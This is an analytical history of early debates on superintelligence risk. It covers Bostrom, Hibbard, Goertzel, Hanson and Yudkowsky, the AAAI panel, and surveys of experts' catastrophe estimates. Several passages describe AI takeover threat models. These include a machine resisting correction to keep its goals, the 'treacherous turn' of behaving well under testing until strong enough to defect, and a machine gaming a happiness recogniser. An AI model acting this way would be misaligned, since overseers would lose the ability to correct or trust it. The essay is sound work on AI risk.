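Bostrom treated superintelligence as both a danger and a remedy, sometimes in the same paper. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never get far beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was desirable, and in a "whimper", it gradually loses what made it valuable.

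Bostrom listed the possible causes of a bang roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Superintelligence could also cause a shriek, for example if a small group controlled the first one and gave it their own eccentric values. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes combined below 25%.

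He still wanted superintelligence early. He thought people would eventually have to face its dangers anyway, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended could advise them on policy and help them develop defences against nanotechnology faster.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it was hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve. He said it could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. In 1998 he had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a machine whose only goal was park benches, but he now described how a well-meaning team could build something similar by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

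A machine that starts out friendly will act to stay friendly, because giving up a goal makes achieving it less likely. For the same reason, a machine built to make paperclips will resist correction. Bostrom thought that humanity's entire future might depend on the first goal that people chose.

Bostrom concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His argument concerned the same race against nanotechnology that had frightened Yudkowsky in 1999. Suppose, using invented figures, that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of existential disaster and superintelligence a 30% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, so the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is only 30%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. But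 if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence above 44%, people would do better to let nanotechnology come first. Care and speed may call for different schedules, and Bostrom did not say how much care he would give up for speed.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how much delay is worth accepting for the sake of safety. He began with a calculation that seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, each star could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹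 a second.

Even if simulated people are impossible, assuming ten billion biological people per star gives a population of 10²³ at any one time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed urgent. He reasoned that extinction would permanently prevent us from using the stars, whereas a delay would only postpone it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

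He gives the result without the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the stars remain usable for T years and humanity has a probability p of surviving to use them. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of their value. If the delay also raises the chance of survival by Δp, then waiting and not waiting are equally good when

(p + Δp) × (1 − d/T) = p, which gives d = T × Δp / (p + Δp).

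If T is a billion years and the chance of survival rises from 75% to 76%, the longest delay worth accepting is 1 billion × 0.01 / 0.76, or about 13 million years. For any gain of one percentage point, the answer is at least 10 million years, because the chance of survival cannot exceed 100%. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure would be higher.

The result depends on counting people who do not exist yet, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to wait. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to actual people, not because it prevents others from living. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before technology can save them. At the death rate of the early 2000s, and with a 30% chance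 of a good outcome, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of about four years to the people alive at the time. For someone who counts future people equally, it is worth a delay of about 32 million years.

Bostrom showed that safety matters more than speed if future people count, but he did not show that any particular delay makes people safer. This was consistent with his recommending superintelligence "as soon as possible" in the same year, because he thought its early arrival would reduce the total risk.

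The argument is also hard to apply. If one percentage point is worth 10 million years, a millionth of a percentage point is worth ten years. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect that precisely, or even be sure whether so small an effect is positive or negative. Bostrom's practical advice, which he had called "Maxipok" in 2002, was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

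### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had argued since 2001 for machines that value human happiness. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he accused the Institute of making a fundamental error by leaving out politics.

Hibbard wrote that individual researchers would have the crucial ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Their owners would choose the machines' values, and he expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone, by getting elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

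In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had rejected regulation. He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that trusting individuals' good intentions has proved dangerous in the past. But Yudkowsky's argument was about the researchers' competence, and Hibbard had a better reply to that, which was that the researchers would not be in charge.

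Later that month Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that governments could prohibit AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1. Hibbard's default outcome is as bleak as Yudkowsky's, but he feared that employers would not want their programmers to give a machine good goals, whereas Yudkowsky feared that programmers would not know how to do so.

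In response, the Institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. He also answered objections on the SL4 mailing list. One objection was that regulation would hold back law-abiding projects and let outlaws win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the American government might pay for safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the world would be more cooperative by the time it mattered.

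Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the main disagreement was about speed. Inspectors and legislators would have time to act if intelligent machines improved gradually, but not if a radical insight caused one machine to improve suddenly. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, while Yudkowsky had told designers to plan for weeks or hours.

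Yudkowsky's best-known reply to Hibbard concerned the machines' values. Hibbard wanted machines to learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward, and thought that software could soon recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky attacked this proposal with his example of the microscopic smiles. Hibbard protested that such a machine would recognise faces better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. But if its reward depends on a recogniser's score, the machine can make the pictures even though it can tell them apart from real people.

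A regulator who required Hibbard's design would therefore have spread the flaw to every project. Even a perfect design would not have resolved Hibbard's own objection, because nothing would require the owners of the largest computers to use it.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In 2008 the Institute helped fund OpenCog, and he took the title of director of research at the Institute, although he never directed any of its research apart from his own project. He was only an adviser by October 2010, when he published a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Commenters on his recent writing about his AGI work had told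 him that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and one had compared it to the Holocaust.

Goertzel's first, rough version of the Scary Idea is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". His more careful version applies this only to people who build it without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI". This version is a claim about the default outcome and allows that a safe design might exist.

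He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the idea, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
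- A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly will very probably lead to a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. He wrote that an argument that something scary is possible is very different from an argument that it is likely, and he thought nobody yet knew the chance that a hard takeoff would turn out badly.

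He was right that the Institute's supporters needed to show that the outcome was more than possible if they wanted to call it "highly likely". But a much smaller risk could still justify great caution. If a hard takeoff has a 30% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, the Scary Idea is false but the chance of extinction is still 15%.

Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people using early AGI. He also suspected that humanity would not survive its other technologies without help from advanced machines. He thought delay would harm people too. Arguing against a commenter who had mentioned the Holocaust, he suggested that anyone who held back beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

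He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knew how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough for a proof. He expected any practical AGI to be somewhat unpredictable because it would have limited computing power. He preferred to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect them from dangerous technology.

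LessWrong members discussed the post in a thread headed *Ben Goertzel* (2010), and many debated his suggestion that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. One commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because a machine that destroyed people would lose endless opportunities to cooperate with them. Another asked the first how much empathy they had for an *E. coli* bacterium.

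Someone else appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 chips or 100 designs, and a person can make 1 chip or 5 designs. The machine gives up a chip for every design it makes. If it buys the person's 5 designs for 2.5 chips, it saves 2.5 chips, and the person gets more chips than the 1 they could have made in that hour. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out that besides trading with people or ignoring them, the machine may be able to turn them into something more useful. If the land and energy that keep a person alive could run equipment that makes 10 chips an hour, the machine gains more from replacing the person than from trading.

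Nesov's reply rebuts one reason to think that an AI indifferent to humans would spare them. It does not support the two premises Goertzel doubted most, that a hard takeoff is likely and that human values are fragile.

Some readers seem to have shared Goertzel's wish for a clearer argument. One commenter wrote that companies and governments already chase money, growth and votes in ways that nobody can stop, and that a more intelligent optimiser would be harder to control. Someone called Michael asked for this argument as an essay or, ideally, as literature for the Institute. Three days after Goertzel's post, a LessWrong member published a post called *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. Goertzel stayed on good enough terms with the Institute to publish a long dialogue about their differences in 2012 with Muehlhauser, by then its executive director.

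### Bostrom in 2014

Goertzel had named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil among the thinkers who knew the Scary Idea but did not accept it. Four years later, Bostrom (2014) came much closer to accepting it in *Superintelligence*. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and most of the book either leads up to that question or looks for a way to avoid that outcome.

In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructs the central claim of Bostrom's book as saying that existential catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is weaker than "highly likely". Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's abilities are largely independent of its goals. He adds that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to survive, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. If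 the first superintelligence is powerful enough to take control of the Earth's resources, people survive only if its goals happen to include them.

Bostrom also described a problem for anyone who, like Goertzel, hoped to learn about AGI by experiment. A machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people might otherwise change it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this "the treacherous turn".

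Suppose researchers think a machine is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A friendly machine always passes their test, and a hostile one that understands the test has a 95% chance of passing. A pass then lowers the chance that the machine is hostile only from 50% to about 49%. This is much less of a problem for Goertzel's artificial toddlers, which would be too simple to plan a deception and so would reveal their faults. However, it is hard to tell when a system is no longer that simple.

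In 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but he later compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The sensible thing would be to put it down and find an adult, but he thought there were too many children for all of them to do so. He still hoped people could use their one advantage, the chance to make the first move, to bring about a "controlled detonation".

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book, interpreted Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with the work restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that it is rational to assume people will solve the problem, and that they should not let "very improbable negative outcomes" delay the benefits. *Astronomical Waste* argues that even a small chance of extinction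 outweighs a long delay. On that reasoning, the improbability of a bad outcome would not be enough to justify Agar's conclusion.

### Hanson's many winners

Hanson doubted that one machine's goals would determine everyone's future. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability through self-improvement.

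Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the results to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 had proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team then built many of them, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood how powerful computers could be years before almost anyone else, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs should be an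 exception.

Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The leader gains more if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap shrinks if competitors can copy one another, if they share standards, or if they need one another's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

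Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions mattered and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not make them more intelligent, whereas an AI that improves its own mind also improves its ability to make further improvements. This difference does not answer Hanson's older objection that improvements get harder to find.

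Hanson's alternative could also be fast. He thought that computer emulations of human brains might lead to an economy that doubled in size within weeks, but he expected the gains to spread through many firms and places rather than concentrate in one.

Suppose that each AI project has a 30% chance of building a machine that cares about people. If one project takes over the world, people have a 30% chance of a splendid future. If a hundred equal projects share the world and succeed or fail independently, about thirty of the machines will care about people. Some powerful machines will then almost certainly care about people, but they will be in a minority, and everyone's welfare will depend on laws, property and bargaining. However, the projects may not fail independently, because firms that copy one another's designs, as Hanson expected, may also copy one another's mistakes.

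Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's first wording, which seemed to treat a dominant machine as unfriendly by definition. He replied that a single mind more powerful than all the others could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom had described such a mind as a possible protection against a future in which minds that spend resources on things they enjoy lose out to minds that put everything into competing. He called this outcome a "whimper" and thought that preventing it might require a single highest authority, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

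### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

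*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) is an interim report from a panel of three groups, one of which considered the most radical predictions. That group's members took Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view and associated the catastrophic view with popular novels and films. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI.

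They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and technical work on how likely the different versions were and what would follow from each.

Horvitz and Selman gave few reasons for the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They described AI's progress as "relatively graceful" and said that researchers themselves found it somewhat disappointing. This is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Someone could share all the panel's doubts and still believe that an intelligence explosion would by default lead to extinction. The panel gave no figure for "low likelihood", and by Bostrom's arithmetic even a low likelihood would have deserved a great deal of attention.

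In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the report, its co-chair, Selman, recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Neural networks had made this possible with far more data and computing power, an advance he said nobody had predicted. Other researchers did not change their minds. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Etzioni, one of the original panellists, calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

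In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a new long-running project to the panel. Selman reported that researchers still had no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. He suggested agreeing on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it. In his slides he called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term.

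## How likely did they think a good outcome was?

Horvitz and Selman's panel thought the radical outcomes were unlikely but did not say how unlikely. Between 2008 and 2013, researchers at Oxford and in the AI field ran four surveys in which they asked for numerical estimates. In the best-known result, experts saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence turning out badly, but this figure depends heavily on which experts replied.

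Computer scientists had disagreed about this for decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took around 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

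### Extinction before 2100

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford that July for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers, meaning the middle ones, included these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
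| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants rated AI and nanotechnological weapons as the joint most likely causes of extinction. For natural pandemics, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was a hundredth of the estimate for a billion deaths, but for AI the two were the same. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

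The 5% combines the chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone. A participant who gave 5% and thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of being built by then must have put the chance that it would kill everyone, once built, at 10%. The question left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, which Bostrom counted as existential disasters. The 19% for all causes is therefore not directly comparable with the 25% that he set as a reasonable minimum in 2002.

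Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people replied. They left blank answers out of the medians, but some people may have meant a blank as zero, which would make the published figures too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when a form lists it separately. Some participants wanted policymakers to avoid funding the emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them.

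### Two conferences on machine intelligence

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations. All but four were actively doing AI research.

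Participants in the survey estimated the chance of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if an AGI passed the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person. They gave separate estimates for an AGI built by an open-source project, by the United States military and by a company seeking profit. The answers "diverged wildly". Four people put the chance above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four people gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the builder mattered. Some worried more about the machine itself, and others about the people who controlled it.

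"Negative" could include outcomes in which nobody dies, such as one participant's prediction that AGI would eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, describes the question as asking about a "strongly" negative outcome, which is still far short of extinction. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. That bias concerns timing and could push estimates of danger either way.

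Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled participants at another conference, held by the Future of Humanity Institute that January. They collected 35 forms, from about 41% of those present. They defined human-level machine intelligence as able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants divided 100% among five possible "ultimate consequences" of creating it, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

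The participants gave more weight to the two extremes than to the middle. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the group had not split into optimists and pessimists. This combination had puzzled Kip Werking in 2006, and an average would hide it. Suppose Dora puts 45% on each extreme and 10% on neutral, while Emil puts 100% on neutral. Both expect a neutral result on average, but only Dora has much reason to pay for safety research.

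People who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were also more likely to expect neutral consequences (a correlation of 0.8). Professional background made no significant difference, although with 35 people only a large difference would have shown up. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the participants had selected themselves and that some had come in groups that presumably shared opinions.

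### One in three

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to survey people outside this group. They wrote to people at two sets of conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI, to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and to the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each then divided 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run impact on humanity. The averages are below. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

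| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
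| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The "one in three" is the combined share that all respondents gave to the two bad outcomes in the last two columns, 31%. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they were much more pessimistic. The most cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined 21%, and the Greek researchers gave them 19%. If each group counted equally, the total would be about 28%.

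The AGI group assigned the highest average probability to catastrophe, but also one of the highest to an extremely good result. Most of its members did technical work on AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain their fears. They also expected faster progress, giving a median 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 50% among the most cited authors.

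Müller and Bostrom published averages for this question but medians for the others. A few high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14% but the median is 5%. Müller and Bostrom also present these answers as opinions about superintelligence, but they asked about a machine that does most jobs, so respondents who doubted that superintelligence would follow were judging a less dramatic event.

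The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had not replied, to find out whether they felt the same, and got three answers. They compared only the dates in those answers, so the exercise does not show whether non-respondents expected a better outcome.

### Individuals and their reasons

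Few people gave numbers in these years. Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30% chance in 1999, but Anissimov and Emerson put no figures on their pessimism in 2006. The clearest estimate from near the Institute came from one of its donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In May 2011 he discussed the Institute by telephone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The notes, which both men edited, record Tallinn's estimate of "the probability of us dying from an AGI disaster" as "in double digits" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he did not say by when. He compared his position to having a terminal disease, where even an imperfect attempt at a cure is better than doing nothing.

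Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He found the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would probably not apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might set it off. The vagueness of these concepts is a reason to distrust any probability estimate, because a probability needs a clearly defined event. But this objection applies less to the 2008 survey, since people can recognise human extinction without agreeing on what makes an AI friendly.

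In 2010, a LessWrong member raised a different problem in a thread called *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Institute's initials). The member could not judge "any nested probability estimations" and asked what data lay behind them. Modest disagreements about each step of such an estimate can produce a large disagreement about the result. For example, if a conclusion needs four independent premises, it has a 41% chance of being true when each premise has an 80% chance, but only a 6% chance when each has a 50% chance.

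The main reply is evidently by Yudkowsky, since its writer plans to return to Friendly AI research after finishing a book. He recommended his debate with Hanson, and wrote that many "disjunctive" arguments, any one of which would be enough, led to the conclusion that AI ability would leap suddenly. If three independent arguments each had a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 66%. But arguments from the same few people tend to share assumptions, so if one fails the others may too, and the true figure would be lower.

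Yudkowsky also denied that uncertainty was a reason to withhold a numerical estimate. He wrote that "suspending judgment is not a realistic policy" and that the estimate itself should reflect any difficulty in judging. People who treat unknown odds as worse than known ones can contradict themselves. For example, many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture of the two, whether red or black wins the prize. Both preferences make sense only if red and black are each less than 50% likely to be drawn from the second urn, which is impossible. Yudkowsky was right that a donor has to act on some estimate, even an unspoken one, but that estimate may not be good enough to persuade anyone else.

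In the same thread, a donor who had covered more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs that year said unfriendly AI was "far more likely" than Friendly AI and expected the Institute to fail. The donor gave money anyway because they had found no group with a better chance of success.

### The Uncertain Future

The Institute declined to make its own forecast, but it built a website, The Uncertain Future, where visitors could make theirs. According to Timelines, work on the site began in 2008, it appeared around October 2009, and the Institute announced a test version that December. The Institute released the code as open source in February 2011. The site's stated aim was to let people form a "rigorous, mathematically consistent model" of how advanced technologies would affect civilisation over the next hundred years.

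Asking for consistent estimates is useful. For example, a visitor might guess that there is a 70% chance of human-level AI this century and a 40% chance that some disaster will prevent it. Those guesses add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. If the visitor instead puts the chance of such a disaster at 20%, and the chance of AI without one at 70%, the chance of AI is 0.8 × 70%, or 56%.

But a consistent forecast can still be wrong, and the site gave visitors some guidance. On the risk of disaster, it summarised an argument from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* that people cannot learn from a catastrophe nobody survives, so the danger may be greater than many think. Visitors could then press a button to load a set of probabilities labelled with Bostrom's name.

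### Different events, different numbers

It is tempting to line these figures up and look for a trend, but they measure different things.

| Source and figure | Event | What the person assumes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: median 5% | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction | Nothing | 2100 |
| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009: above 60% from four of 21 people | An outcome negative for humanity | An AGI from a named type of builder passes the Turing test | None stated |
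| Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011: Tallinn's "double digits" | Death in an AGI disaster | Nothing | None stated |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: average 18% | Existential catastrophe | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | None |

One person could give both the 5% and the 18%, so the difference does not necessarily show a rise in pessimism. In an invented example, Farah puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% if high-level machine intelligence ever exists. She also thinks that it has an 80% chance of existing by 2100, that half the catastrophes it might cause would happen by then, and that 70% of those would involve extinction. Her answer to the 2008 question is 0.18 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 5%.

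Respondents to these surveys could factor in the chance that somebody would solve the safety problem first, because none of the surveys asked for the default outcome. The Institute's warnings mostly concerned the default outcome, as did the LessWrong donor's remark that unfriendly AI was "likely the default state". Someone could agree with that remark and still give catastrophe an 18% chance if they were very confident in safety research.

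### Researchers since 2023

The closest recent match to the early questions is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covers 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, researchers who completed the survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth.

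The median risk estimate from AI researchers in 2023 was close to the median from the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, although the 2008 question had a deadline of 2100 and counted only extinction. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a similar average of 8%. The AGI and philosophy groups of 2012 look more pessimistic than the 2023 researchers, but some of the gap may come from comparing their averages with a median.

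Researchers in a larger survey seemed more optimistic. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024, before AI models that reason at length appeared. It reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats were not the main answer (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

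These results are compatible with a median of 5% for extinction, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance, worry more about a nearly certain harm, and still expect AI to do more good than harm overall. The 54% is not comparable with the 52% that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave to good outcomes, because the team asked about AI in general and because the 54% is a share of people, while the 52% is an average probability.

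The Institute's staff were much more pessimistic than the researchers in either of these surveys. Anissimov thought a bad outcome more likely than a good one, and Emerson seems to have agreed. Even the most pessimistic group that Müller and Bostrom later surveyed gave bad outcomes only a 36% chance. The evidence of unusual pessimism is weaker for the people who attended the Oxford conferences, and the 2008 poll provides hardly any.

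Opinion may have shifted again since 2024. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate by a senior employee of a leading AI company that would fall in Tallinn's "double digits". In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference doesn't show how likely they thought catastrophe was, since someone who puts the chance at only 5% could hold it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

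## Why did the Singularity Institute stop speaking of the Singularity and start speaking of risk?

The Singularity Institute made no forecast of its own, but it had to state its main purpose on its tax returns. *Timelines* quotes four versions of that statement.

| Tax years | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a community of researchers working on AGI and on safe and Friendly AI |
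| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to foster research on safe AGI, and to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| From 2013 | To ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

Other sources confirm the 2013 wording. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, still includes that sentence. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a charity profile drawn from tax data, gives the full text, in which MIRI also says it will do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a superhuman intelligence "with humane, stable goals". Siviq and Timelines both print "leasers" where MIRI must have meant "leaders", so the error is probably MIRI's and both copies are probably accurate. Timelines is the only source for the three older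 versions.

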